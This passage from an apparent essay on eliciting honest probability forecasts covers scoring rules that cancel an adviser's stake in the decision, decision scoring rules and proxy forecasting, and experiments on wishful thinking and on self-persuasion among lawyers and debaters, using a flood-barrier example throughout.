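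An engineer who wants the barrier built regardless of the river can credibly tell the city less than one who only wants it somewhat higher. Wolitzky notes that if the adviser always prefers the same one of two actions, the adviser conveys nothing in any equilibrium. The engineer would say whatever persuades the city to build, at every credence. The city can still learn something by asking a different question. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller gains equally from selling either, so has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Likewise, an engineer who would earn the same on two barrier designs can credibly say which is less likely to fail, even if nothing they say about the need for a barrier is informative.

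Real advisers usually face some penalty for lying, if only the trouble of explaining why a report differs from the firm's own model. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) studies advisers who face a penalty for departing from a private reference point like that model. Even a very small penalty can let the decision-maker learn nearly everything, whereas with no penalty the result is cheap talk again. The advisers inflate their reports heavily, but the decision-maker can undo the inflation, much as an analyst could subtract 0.10 from the engineer's number. Probabilities leave little room for this because they stop at 1. Bertomeu summarises an earlier result by Kartik for messages with an upper limit, in which advisers with low values reveal them and those with high values all send the highest message. The city could then tell a credence of 0.1 from one of 0.2, but not 0.6 from 0.9.

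### Cancelling the stake

Instead of trying to outweigh the bonus with a larger penalty, the city can take the bonus away. Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, calls a payment of this kind a compensation rule and shows exactly which ones work. Suppose the expert knows how the city will decide and the city knows what each decision is worth to the expert. A payment C makes honesty optimal at every credence if and only if it has the form

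C(r, x) = S(r, x) − v(d(r), x),

where S is a proper scoring rule, d(r) is the decision the city takes after a report of r, and v is what that decision is worth to the expert if the outcome is x.

The expert receives C from the city and v from the decision. These add up to S, so v cancels and the expert faces an ordinary proper scoring rule, which makes honesty optimal. Conversely, if some payment C makes honesty optimal at every credence, the total C + v is by definition a proper scoring rule, and C must be that rule minus v.

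Boutilier states the theorem in terms of convex curves. The curve shows the average total that an honest expert receives at each credence. If an expert with credence p reports r instead, the expert earns, on average, the height at p of the line tangent to the curve at r. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above it, so the false report cannot earn more on average than the honest one. For the quadratic penalty, the curve is −kp(1 − p), and the gap between the curve and the line at p is k(r − p)².

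In the barrier example, the city keeps the quadratic penalty with k = 100 and deducts 4 from the engineer's pay whenever it builds. For an engineer who believes 0.3, the averages in thousands of dollars are:

| Report | Decision | Penalty | Bonus | Total without deduction | Total with deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Do not build | 21 | 0 | −21 | −21 |
| 0.4 | Build | 22 | 4 | −18 | −22 |

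Lying is better than honesty by 3 without the deduction and worse by 1 with it. The city can add any flat fee without changing the comparison.

The fee affects whether the engineer agrees to take part. An engineer who expects the city to build anyway can refuse to give a forecast and still collect the bonus, so the terms must leave them with at least $4,000 on average, whatever they believe. Boutilier identifies the cheapest rule that achieves this. It pays experts the difference in value to them between their favourite decision and the actual one. Here it pays $4,000 if the city does not build and nothing if it does. The engineer then ends up with $4,000 whatever the city decides, and so has no reason either to lie or to be accurate.

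Adding a quadratic penalty with k = 1 supplies that reason at little cost. A flat fee of $4,250 covers the largest average penalty, which is $250 at a credence of 0.5. The city then pays the engineer who believes 0.3 about $4,040 on average. Because the deduction has already cancelled the bonus, the penalty no longer has to outweigh it, and $1,000 is enough where $100,000 was not before.

A penalty that small may not pay for the work of forming an opinion, a problem that Liu and Saona treat at length. Suppose a month in the archives would move the engineer's credence from 0.3 to either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal chances. Under a quadratic penalty, the knowledge is worth k times the variance of the new credence. The variance is 0.04, so the knowledge is worth $40 with k = 1 and $4,000 with k = 100.

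It also requires the city to know the bonus exactly. If the city believes the bonus is 3 when it is really 4, the engineer still gains 1 from a decision to build. With k = 100, the range of misreporting is √(1/100) = 0.1, so engineers with credences from 0.3 to 0.4 report 0.4. If the city believes the bonus is 5, it deducts too much, and engineers with credences from 0.4 to 0.5 report slightly less than 0.4 to avoid the deduction. Either way, the worst resulting decision costs the city $10 million on average, compared with $20 million if it had deducted nothing. With k = 1, underestimating the bonus by 1 would lead every engineer with a credence below 0.4 to report 0.4.

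Boutilier proves general limits of this kind. If the city knows what each decision is worth to the expert to within a margin of δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. The limit falls to δ if the city estimates every value the same way, such as by always using the bottom of its range. In that case, the report can move by at most √(2δ/m), where m measures how sharply the payment curve bends. In the barrier example, m is 2k, or 200, so a margin of 1 limits the move to 0.1, as before. Only a misreport that carries the city across its threshold can change the decision, so the curve needs to bend sharply only around 0.4 and can penalise errors lightly elsewhere.

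The city doesn't need to reveal its threshold. It can announce the scoring rule and promise to deduct from the engineer's payment whatever its eventual decision is worth to the engineer, who only needs to be able to check afterwards what the city decided. Keeping the threshold secret without making this deduction is less effective. An engineer who doesn't know the threshold has a weaker reason to exaggerate, but one whose true probability is 0.35 and who suspects the threshold is nearby will still be tempted to do so.

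### Paying for a recommendation

Advisers often recommend an action as well as stating a probability. Suppose an adviser knows that one barrier design would keep a town dry with probability 0.7 and that another would certainly fail. The city asks which design is better and how likely it is to work, builds the one recommended, and charges the adviser a Brier penalty for the forecast. An adviser who recommends the good design and honestly forecasts 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21, while one who recommends the bad design and forecasts certain failure receives no penalty. The adviser can therefore minimise the expected penalty by recommending the useless barrier, because its performance is easier to predict.

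Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that this difficulty is general. If a payment never gives an adviser a reason to recommend the wrong action, it can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended action's expected utility to the decision-maker, and not also about, say, how much the results might vary. All such payments amount to giving or selling the adviser shares in the outcome.

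Suppose a share pays 1 if the town stays dry and 0 if it floods. The city sells shares at a price equal to the number already sold, so μ shares cost μ²/2. An adviser who has recommended the good design values each share at 0.7 and stops buying when the price reaches 0.7, so the number of shares bought reveals the adviser's forecast. The adviser makes 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.7²/2 = 0.245 on average, and would make nothing by recommending the design that fails. Oesterheld and Conitzer also conclude that advisers must not be allowed to sell shares short, because they could then profit from the project's failure and would have a reason to recommend a bad design.

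Their adviser has no interest in the decision apart from the payment, but shares also limit the damage when an adviser does have an outside interest. Suppose the engineer with the $4,000 bonus must bear 0.1 percent of the city's losses, in return for a flat fee. The engineer then pays $40,000 if the city builds and $100,000 if a flood strikes an unprotected town. After the bonus, building costs the engineer $36,000, so the engineer will push for it at any credence above 0.36. Only credences between 0.36 and 0.4 lead to a wrong decision, and the city loses at most $4 million on average. The quadratic penalty with k = 100 also exposes the engineer to a loss of at most $100,000, but the engineer can still gain by misreporting any credence between 0.2 and 0.4. The share works better because a misreport costs the engineer more when it costs the city more. But the share gives the engineer no reason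 to distinguish a credence of 0.1 from one of 0.3, since the city would not build in either case.

### Private stakes and missing outcomes

All these schemes need an estimate of what the decision is worth to the expert, and the expert has reasons to hide it. An engineer who faces a deduction equal to the bonus will say that the bonus is small. If the city instead pays compensation when it does not build, the same engineer will say that the bonus is large. Some stakes have no obvious price, such as the embarrassment of contradicting one's own earlier advice. Boutilier replies that decision-makers nearly always know something about the expert's stake. A chief executive has at least a rough idea of what a division head would gain from a new project, and would have no grounds for confidence in the forecast if they ignored that interest. The decision-maker can then use the limits above to work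 out how much a better estimate of the stake would be worth. An AI debater's stake is easier to estimate, because its developers set the reward for winning and know it exactly.

The payments must also match the stakes, which may be far larger than a bonus. If the adviser is the firm itself and the contract would bring it $4 million in profit, the city must be ready to pay it about $4 million when it decides not to build. That could be worth paying if the firm believes the probability is 0.3, since building would waste $10 million on average, but not if the firm believes it is 0.38, since the average waste would be only $2 million. Boutilier accepts that compensation makes sense only if the expert's stake is small compared with the decision-maker's, if their interests mostly agree, or if the expert has to give a forecast anyway, as an employee might. The total subsidy also grows in proportion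 to the number of interested experts consulted. Barring the adviser's firm from the contract would often be cheaper, and would reduce its stake to zero.

The outcomes of many of the most important events will not be known until long after the expert has retired. This weakens the scoring rule much more than the deduction. The city knows at once whether it has decided to build, so if the engineer's bonus does not depend on the flood, the city can cancel the bonus the same day. But it must wait decades to reward accuracy. In the meantime, the engineer would have no financial reason to lie or to work hard on the estimate.

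Sometimes the decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome. If a regulator bans a pesticide, nobody will find out how many birth defects it would have caused. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, show that a decision-maker can still reward honest forecasts for every option by choosing partly at random. Each option must have some chance of being chosen, and the part of the payment that depends on the outcome is divided by that chance, so it is multiplied by 100 if an option with a 1 percent chance is chosen. The regulator would sometimes have to permit products it believed to be harmful, and would occasionally owe a very large sum. Chen and Kash's model also assumes that the expert does not care which option is chosen.

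*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) instead proposes scoring experts on their forecasts of something observable that stands in for the consequences of each action. This separates their pay from the decision and lets the decision-maker simply choose the best option. The city could score the engineer on forecasts of the river's highest level in each of the next five winters. The method is only as good as the stand-in, since an engineer could forecast ordinary winters accurately and still exaggerate the chance of the extreme one.

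Another option is peer prediction, which pays experts according to how their reports compare with those of their peers and so doesn't depend on outcomes. But *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) reports that no known model of peer prediction handles interests from outside the payment scheme. If every hydrologist in the region hopes for work on the barrier, their reports can agree closely and all be too high.

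The timing of a deduction may matter as much as its size, and the same can be true when experimenters pay human debaters for accuracy. If the city announces the deduction before the engineer opens the river records, the engineer has no financial reason to look for evidence of floods, so the deduction may prevent some self-persuasion as well as misreporting. A deduction announced after the engineer has spent months preparing the firm's case comes too late to prevent that self-persuasion.

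## Does wanting an outcome raise its stated probability?

A householder who wants to stay dry may understate the probability of a flood, and a city can't remove that wish the way it can cancel the engineer's bonus. Psychologists usually call this kind of wishful thinking desirability bias.

Surveys seem to show a strong link between wanting an outcome and expecting it. Before the 1932 U.S. presidential election, 93 percent of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73 percent of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, point out that such figures do not show that the wish caused the expectation. What voters know about a candidate can make them both like the candidate and expect a victory, and some people come to support whoever looks likely to win. Krizan and Windschitl therefore reviewed only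 experiments in which the researchers controlled what people wanted, and found 17 reports of such experiments.

### The marked-card experiments

The oldest design comes from a 1951 experiment by Marks, who gave children pairs of card packs and told them what share of each pack was picture cards (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent). Both packs in a pair had the same share, but a picture card earned a point in one and lost a point in the other. Before each draw, Marks asked the children whether they really expected a picture. When 10 percent of the cards were pictures, almost half the children expected one if it would earn a point, and none did if it would lose a point.

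Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates in 1953 and found a much smaller effect. Across all the packs, the students expected a marked card 61 percent of the time when it would win points and 48 percent of the time when it would lose them. Later experimenters used small sums of money instead of points. Krizan and Windschitl pooled 12 samples of adults (841 people) and found that the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it. That is roughly the difference between 60 percent and 40 percent of people predicting it.

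The psychologist Julian Rotter objected in 1954 that people in these experiments had no reason to keep their expectations apart from their wishes, so they might be stating their wishes. If so, the effect should shrink when experimenters pay for correct predictions or stress accuracy. It was only slightly smaller in studies where they did (an odds ratio of 2.09, compared with 2.31 in the others), although a comparison of so few studies could easily miss a moderate difference. The effect might also arise because people who draw their own card feel they can influence it. Budescu and Bruderman tested this by having the experimenter draw for some participants, which made no difference to predictions in two of their three experiments.

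The effect tended to be largest when exactly half the cards were marked. Someone who always predicts the card they want will then be right half the time, as will someone who always predicts the other one. A person can therefore believe that the probability is exactly 0.5 and predict the pleasant card every time without losing accuracy, so a large gap in predictions can occur even if nobody's credence is biased.

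### When people state a number

In games of chance, the effect of wanting an outcome disappeared when experimenters asked people how likely a card was to be drawn, or how confident they were of drawing it. Krizan and Windschitl pooled nine samples and found an average difference of 0.01 standard deviations between wanted and unwanted outcomes, with about half the individual results pointing toward pessimism. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list games of chance among the evidence for this bias, but that evidence comes from people's predictions, whereas analysts mostly ask for probabilities.

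Someone who has just heard that three cards in ten are marked can simply repeat 0.3, but analysts ask experts for probabilities that nobody can look up. In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995) showed people a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads in two colours, without telling them the proportions, and asked for the probability of drawing one of the colours at random. People gave no higher estimates when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money.

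Bar-Hillel and Budescu also wrote short stories about rivals, such as two firms bidding for a contract. Making one firm more appealing did not raise its judged chance of winning. Promising participants a prize if that firm won did raise it, but only slightly. In a last experiment, some people would win a prize if the Dow Jones share index moved by more than 20 points in a week, and others would win if it did not. The two groups gave similar probabilities, but they were also paid for accuracy, and some participants' comments suggested that this payment had suppressed any bias.

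Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that desire can affect which evidence comes to mind, but not the probability people assign once they have the evidence. This fits the jar of beads, where all the evidence is visible. It also suggests that the householder would go wrong by forgetting the wet winters, and that someone with the full river record would judge it fairly.

Krizan and Windschitl found only seven experiments on events other than games of chance. Five gave enough detail to pool, and they showed a small average effect of 0.20 standard deviations. The results varied widely. In two experiments on a darts contest, people put their own player's chance of winning 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the other team did. In a trivia contest, people were too optimistic about their teammate's chances on easy subjects, such as fast food chains, and too pessimistic on hard ones, such as baroque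 music. One explanation is that wanting the teammate to win made people think about the teammate and forget that the opponent would face the same questions.

### Why predictions move more

Windschitl, Smith and colleagues proposed in *The desirability bias in predictions* (2010) that people are often realistic about how likely something is, but guess in the direction they want when the choice feels arbitrary. Price and Marquez had suggested that people need a lower probability to predict a good outcome than a bad one. For example, someone might predict a win whenever its probability is above 0.4, but predict a loss only when its probability is above 0.6. In both accounts, wanting an outcome doesn't change how likely people think it is, but biases how they turn that probability into a yes-or-no prediction.

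If the bias comes from having only two possible answers, a likelihood question with only two answers should produce it too. Park, Windschitl and colleagues tested this with 269 students in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*. A coin toss assigned each student the red or the white team in a college basketball game, and students whose team won would get a candy bar. They watched about six minutes of the game, up to ten seconds before the end, when white had the ball but trailed by one point. The experimenters then asked half of them which team would win and the other half which team was more likely to win.

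| Percentage who chose red | Assigned to red | Assigned to white |
|---|---|---|
| Which team will win? | 76.3 | 25.9 |
| Which team is more likely to win? | 70.5 | 68.9 |

Wanting white to win greatly affected the predictions but had no visible effect on the likelihood judgments, even though anyone who thinks red is more likely to win should predict red. The students assigned to white apparently saw that red was better placed, but many of those asked for a prediction chose white anyway. In a later study of an obstacle race, the extra bias in predictions again came from people whose runner was behind.

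Park and colleagues think that people hear a request for a prediction as partly a request for a hunch. A separate survey of 101 people weakly supports this. On a five-point scale from "assessment" to "hunch", respondents rated the prediction question 3.34 and the likelihood question 2.88. That difference seems small for such a large effect on the answers, so there may be other causes too.

Experts also make predictions that are inconsistent with their own probabilities. Park and colleagues cite a 2020 study of petroleum exploration in which many experts predicted that a well would succeed while putting its chance of success below 30 percent.

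### Attention and arousal

Even if a stake raises a stated probability, desire may not be the reason. In *Predicting World Cup results* (2008), Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar promised people money if a particular football team, chosen at random, won its next World Cup game. These people thought the team more likely to win than did people who would be paid if its opponent won. But in a follow-up study, the researchers drew attention to one team without promising any money, and people again judged that team more likely to win. The money may therefore have worked only by making people think about the team.

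Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, attributes inflated probabilities to arousal. People with a stake in an event feel excited or afraid, and they mistake that feeling for a sign that the event is likely. If so, both feared and hoped-for events should seem more likely than neutral ones. Vosgerau reports four studies in support, including one with soccer fans, and argues that pessimism may be as common as optimism.

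If arousal makes people overestimate the chance of any outcome they have a stake in, a householder who dreads a flood and a builder who hopes for the repair work would both overestimate the chance of a flood. Comparing only these two would show no difference and miss both errors, so the experiment also needs people with no stake. Arousal cannot easily explain the marked-card results, because people had a stake in both the winning pack and the losing pack.

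### Fans who are paid to be right

A prize of a few dollars may not make people want an outcome very much. Sports fans care much more about who wins. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, asked fans of American professional football to predict every week's games through a 17-week season, and analysed the 386 who answered in at least 14 weeks. Each fan could earn up to $3.50 a week, less 25 cents for each point of average error in their predicted margins. The best forecaster each week also won a $50 gift card.

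The fans' favourite teams won exactly half their games on average, but in every week the fans picked them at least 60 percent of the time. Massey and colleagues found that a fan was about 16 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favourite, after allowing for the teams' strength and the fans' familiarity with them. The bias was as strong after four months of results as after four weeks, even though the fans got better at telling which games their team would win. The bias was largest in close games. When bookmakers gave a team an even chance, about 70 percent of its fans picked it.

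The data do not support Massey and colleagues' description of an even chance coming to look like a 70 percent chance. If every fan believed the chance was exactly 0.5 and most of them broke the tie out of loyalty, 70 percent could pick their team without any of them overestimating its chances. The margins that fans predicted are better evidence, because they were also biased toward their favourite team and tie-breaking cannot explain that. Loyalty could still explain it if fans were willing to lose a little money to predict a flattering score.

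In *Is Optimism Real?*, Simmons and Massey (2012) tested whether fans pick their own team out of loyalty rather than belief. They offered 770 fans either $5 or $50 for correctly picking the winner of one game. A fan who privately gives their team a 0.4 chance gives up $1 on average by picking it over the opponent when the prize is $5, and $10 when the prize is $50. Among people asked about their own team, 81.0 percent picked it for $5 and 75.7 percent for $50, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

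Simmons and Massey then looked only at the 313 participants who seemed to believe their own predictions. These people gave their pick a better than even chance and said that they would be surprised if it lost, were extremely motivated to be accurate, and genuinely believed it would win. The bias was somewhat smaller in this group but still clear. A fan could have answered those four questions out of loyalty too, since the prize depended only on the pick. But the fan would have had to stay loyal despite a $10 loss and a series of direct questions, so at least part of the optimism is probably sincere.

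Neither study assigned fans to teams at random. The weekly surveys partly address this, because some fans also rated how much they wanted their team to win each game. These fans were more optimistic in the weeks when they wanted a win more.

### Electric shocks and lost money

Experiments on fear provide the best evidence that a wish can change a sincere judgment. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, flashed a striped patch on a screen for 0.15 seconds and asked people whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds, a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock, and in others a right tilt did. People's answers did not affect whether they received a shock. They identified the tilt correctly 72.3 percent of the time when it was not linked to a shock and 68.6 percent when it was.

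The researchers repeated this with other tasks, using the loss of money as the threat. The last column gives accuracy on harmless patterns minus accuracy on threatening ones, so a positive number means wishful thinking.

| What was at stake | Task | People | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | Tilt of one patch | 60 | 4 |
| Loss of £0.10 or £5 | Tilt of one patch | 221 | 17 |
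| Loss of £1 | Overall tilt of eight patches | 426 | 4 |
| Loss of £1 | More red dots or more blue | 407 | 8 |
| Loss of £0.50 | Tilt of one patch | 300 | 14 |
| Gain of £0.50 | Tilt of one patch | 300 | −5 |

These gaps overstate how far people's answers moved. In the shock experiment, people reported the threatening tilt in 68.6 percent of the rounds where it appeared and 27.7 percent of the rounds where it did not. Overall, they reported it about 48 percent of the time, only 2 points below the true rate of 50 percent. They also stated their confidence in each answer, under a lottery payment that rewarded honesty. The probability they gave to having seen the threatening tilt averaged 48.6 percent, so their stated probabilities were also biased, by about 1.4 points.

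In each of the first four experiments, the bias was larger when the pattern was harder to make out. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and 2.5 for the others.

Paying people for accuracy mostly failed to reduce the bias. In the experiment with eight patches, raising the bonus for a correct answer from £0.05 to £10 made no clear difference to the gap. People took longer and said they concentrated harder, but the patches disappeared too quickly for effort to help. In the dot experiment, people had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. Among those who said they sometimes counted, the larger bonus narrowed the gap. Those who always counted were right 88 percent of the time and showed little bias, whatever the bonus. Payment seems to help when it leads people to get better evidence, not simply because it makes mistakes more expensive.

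The last two rows come from a single experiment, in which both groups faced the same possible earnings. One group began with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever the bad pattern appeared, while the other began with nothing and gained £0.50 whenever the good pattern appeared. Only the first group showed wishful thinking, and it also reported more anxiety. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that earlier laboratory studies found so little wishful thinking because they nearly always offered prizes.

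The slight pessimism in the second group may be a form of insurance. Someone who reports the pattern that pays nothing has a chance of an accuracy bonus in exactly the rounds where they miss the £0.50. Kadane and Winkler's householder would overpay for a note that pays out after a flood for the same reason. People who described themselves as risk-loving showed little of this pessimism, which supports the explanation.

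These results are hard to reconcile with Vosgerau's account. If people mistook arousal for likelihood, the threatening pattern should have seemed more likely, but people reported it less often. However, participants were judging something they had just seen, and forecasting a flood years ahead may work differently.

### What an analyst should expect

An analyst who asks the householder "Will there be a severe flood?" should expect a heavily biased answer. Even an unbiased answer would be of little use, because the city should build at any probability above 0.4, and someone who believes the probability is 0.42 would correctly answer no.

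If the analyst asks for a number, the bias is likely to be small. Krizan and Windschitl found an average effect of 0.20 standard deviations, which would be 3 percentage points if people's estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points. Suppose the householder would have said 0.42 without the wish but says 0.39 because of it. The city then leaves the barrier unbuilt and loses $2 million on average. A 3-point shift cannot cost this city more than $3 million on average, because it changes the decision only when the probability is close to the threshold.

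But the householder's situation combines most of the conditions that made the bias larger in experiments. The outcome is frightening, the evidence is ambiguous, and the householder can't settle the question with more effort, as someone counting dots can. Experimenters also control what evidence people see, whereas a householder has years to notice reassuring facts and forget alarming ones. If Bar-Hillel and Budescu are right that desire affects estimates by influencing which evidence comes to mind, the bias could be much larger than 3 points outside the laboratory.

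The analyst cannot correct for this by adding a fixed amount to everyone's answer. Engelmann and colleagues found that people differed consistently, with most leaning toward the comforting answer and some toward the frightening one. Averaging the answers of a hundred householders would cancel out many of these differences, but not the bias that most of them share.

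## How arguing a side changes factual beliefs

An engineer whose firm wants a written case for a flood barrier has to find reasons to build it and may come to believe them, whereas a householder on the flood plain only hopes that the river stays low. Since the 1950s, researchers have studied this kind of self-persuasion by randomly assigning people a side to argue, including in mock lawsuits and real debating competitions. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) found that experienced debaters at such competitions shifted their factual beliefs toward whichever side they had to argue.

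### One case file, two sides

In 1993, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave 80 undergraduates and 80 law students the file of a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a driver who had hit him. The driver admitted to drinking earlier that day, but the motorcyclist may have been partly to blame. The researchers randomly assigned each student to be the plaintiff or the defendant. Both sides read the same file and then privately predicted how much a judge had awarded. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that the plaintiffs' predictions averaged $14,527 higher than the defendants', a gap of almost half the actual award of $30,560. The two sides' figures for a fair settlement differed by $17,709. The further apart a plaintiff's and defendant's figures were, the less likely the pair was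 to settle.

These students had a financial stake in the award. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the payments in a 1995 version of the experiment. Students earned a $1 bonus for predicting the judge's award to within $5,000. Each pair then had half an hour to negotiate, and every $10,000 paid in the case was worth $1 to them. If they failed to agree, the defendant had to pay the judge's award. Plaintiffs therefore had a reason to hope for a high award, and the gap may include some wishful thinking as well as self-persuasion. Insurance cannot explain the gap, because a plaintiff who wanted to insure against a low award would have predicted one, so that the bonus would offset part of the loss.

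The 1995 version, by Linda Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues, also varied when people learned their role. Some learned it before reading the file. Others read the file, predicted the award, and learned their role only just before negotiating. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, report that the second group showed no self-serving bias and reached agreement more easily. This group had no side when they made their predictions, so the lack of bias there is expected. Their higher settlement rate is better evidence, and it suggests that people who have already judged a case neutrally do not develop the full bias when they learn which side they are on.

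Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. People who knew their role from the start again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication a success because the results were in the same direction. In Schwardmann and colleagues' comparison of the two experiments, knowing one's role early widened the gap in predicted awards by 0.93 standard deviations in the original and 0.39 in the replication, and the gap in settlements judged fair by 1.09 and 0.65. On average, the effects in the replication were about half as large as in the original.

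### Advocates with nothing to gain

An advocate can argue a case without earning anything from the verdict. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) studied 391 students who took part in a mock Supreme Court hearing about insider trading. Each was randomly assigned to be counsel for the government, counsel for the defendant, or a justice. Most had 15 to 30 minutes to read the materials and then argued for ten minutes. In an anonymous survey immediately afterwards, 50 percent of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with 20 percent of the defendant's lawyers and 40 percent of the justices.

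One class had learned their roles five days earlier, and their gap was about the same size, so most of the effect seems to arise within the first hour. An earlier study by Eigen and Listokin found a similar bias in law students who had typically spent more than 30 hours on a case.

Yes-or-no predictions tend to exaggerate the effect of a wish, as the basketball experiment showed. But Spamann also asked students how certain they were, and the probabilities calculated from their answers differed in the same direction. Bias in only 30 percent of the students could have produced the whole 30-point gap, if the other 70 percent would have made the same prediction on either side.

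In two semesters, half of the students saw a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap was 26 points among students who saw the reminder and 31 among the others who had received their roles in class. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the groups were so small that Spamann could have missed a substantial benefit from the reminder.

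### The debating tournaments

Competitive debating already assigns sides at random. In the format that Schwardmann and colleagues studied, two teams of two argue for a motion and two teams argue against it. They learn the motion 15 minutes before they begin and may not look anything up. The researchers surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries, who debated 19 motions at four tournaments. Two took place in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021.

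Debaters answered questions at the start of the tournament, again after each 15-minute preparation, and once more after the hour-long debate but before they heard who had won. The researchers measured three things:

- **Factual beliefs.** Debaters gave the probability of a statement that would help one side. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35 percent of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area.
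- **Confidence in the case.** Debaters gave the probability that the side in favour of the motion would win at least half of the debates in other rooms. Leaving out their own room kept their opinion of their own skill out of the answer.
- **Donations.** Debaters divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one whose work fitted one side of the motion, choosing among nine possible splits.

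The researchers paid for the two probabilities in lottery tickets, using a quadratic scoring rule. The prize was 30 euros in person and either 5 or 50 euros online. Before anyone had a side, the two groups had the same factual beliefs on average. The table shows how far apart their beliefs were later, with standard errors in brackets.

| Gap between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
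|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs, in percentage points | 7.2 (1.1) | 5.1 (1.3) |
| Confidence in the case, in percentage points | 5.9 (1.0) | 7.9 (1.3) |
| Donations, in steps | 0.10 (0.10) | 0.20 (0.10) |

Fifteen minutes of preparation produced a 7-point gap between the two sides' beliefs about factual statements. The gap fell to 5 points during the debate, but that change could be due to chance. The researchers asked about confidence after the debate only at the online tournaments, where the confidence gap had been 6.9 points beforehand, so the rise in confidence is smaller than it looks.

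The debaters did listen to each other. At the online tournaments, the average number of arguments they could list for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. Disagreement along political lines also shrank. Debaters whose politics matched the side in favour of the motion gave facts convenient to that side a probability 4.6 points higher than other debaters did before the debate, but only 1.4 points higher afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the gap between debaters assigned to opposite sides lasted because they spent the hour defending their assigned side, which often didn't match their politics.

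The online adjudicators answered the same factual questions without having a side. On average, they gave the statements that favoured the motion a probability of 54.6 percent, while debaters for the motion gave 60.5 percent and debaters against it gave 51.5 percent. Both sides had therefore moved away from the neutral answer. The two sides averaged 56 percent, only 1.4 points above the adjudicators' figure.

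A gap of 7 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Averaged over all three measures, the effect was about a fifth of the average in seven earlier studies, most of them done in the laboratory. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may have favoured large effects, and that laboratory researchers may have chosen cases that left plenty of room for bias. The effect on factual beliefs also varied by topic. Among the 15 motions with published results, it ranged from 0.83 standard deviations, for a motion on using private military companies against terrorism, to −0.28, for a motion where debaters leaned slightly away from their own side. An analyst should not, then, expect every advocate to be off by 3 or 4 points.

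Experienced debaters showed less bias about facts. The gap was 10 points among those with less than the median years of debating and 4 points among the rest. Experience made no difference to the gap in confidence. Experience was also not randomly assigned, so the smaller factual gap may arise because people who are less prone to self-persuasion stay in debating longer.

Knowing about the bias does not seem to prevent it. The adjudicators, most of them experienced debaters themselves, predicted a gap in factual beliefs of 10.5 points at tournaments where the actual gap was 7.8.

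### Did the debaters believe their answers?

Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros did not reduce the gap in factual beliefs, which was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, but this could have been due to chance. The debaters may have sincerely believed what they said, since they kept saying it when it could cost them ten times as much.

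But the payment is weak evidence for that, because a quadratic rule hardly penalises small errors. If each side moved 3.5 points from its honest credence, its chance of winning the prize would fall by 0.035², or about 0.0012, which is worth 6 cents when the prize is 50 euros and less than 1 cent when it is 5 euros. The researchers also paid for only two of the answers, chosen at random. A debater could therefore have stayed loyal to their side at almost no cost with either prize. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that the larger prize removed more than half of the gap.

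Schwardmann and colleagues give a much higher estimate of what self-persuasion cost debaters, about 2 euros in expected winnings, because debaters won the 50-euro prize with a probability of about 0.65 and adjudicators with a probability of 0.69. But a uniform shift of 3.5 points in the debaters' beliefs would explain only about a thirtieth of that difference. Unless a few debaters' beliefs shifted enormously, most of the difference must have another cause, such as the adjudicators knowing more about the subjects.

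Other evidence that the debaters were sincere is stronger. They had little reason to lie, because their answers did not affect the result of the debate. They faced different factual questions before and after the debate, so they were not just repeating themselves. Only 19 percent guessed roughly what the study was about, and excluding them did not shrink the effect. At the online tournaments, debaters took a final survey on the second day, after arguing at least one unrelated motion, and the gap was still 80 percent of its post-debate size. Spamann cites similar evidence from a mock criminal case by Engel and Glöckner, in which the bias persisted after participants' roles ended. According to Stark and Milyavsky, even an offer of 100 euros for accurate predictions of the verdict did not reduce the bias in that experiment.

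### Facts moved more clearly than donations

In the tournaments, having a side to argue swayed advocates' factual beliefs more than their values. Before the debate, the gap between the two sides' factual beliefs was 0.26 standard deviations. The gap in donations, which measured values, was 0.05, too small to tell apart from zero.

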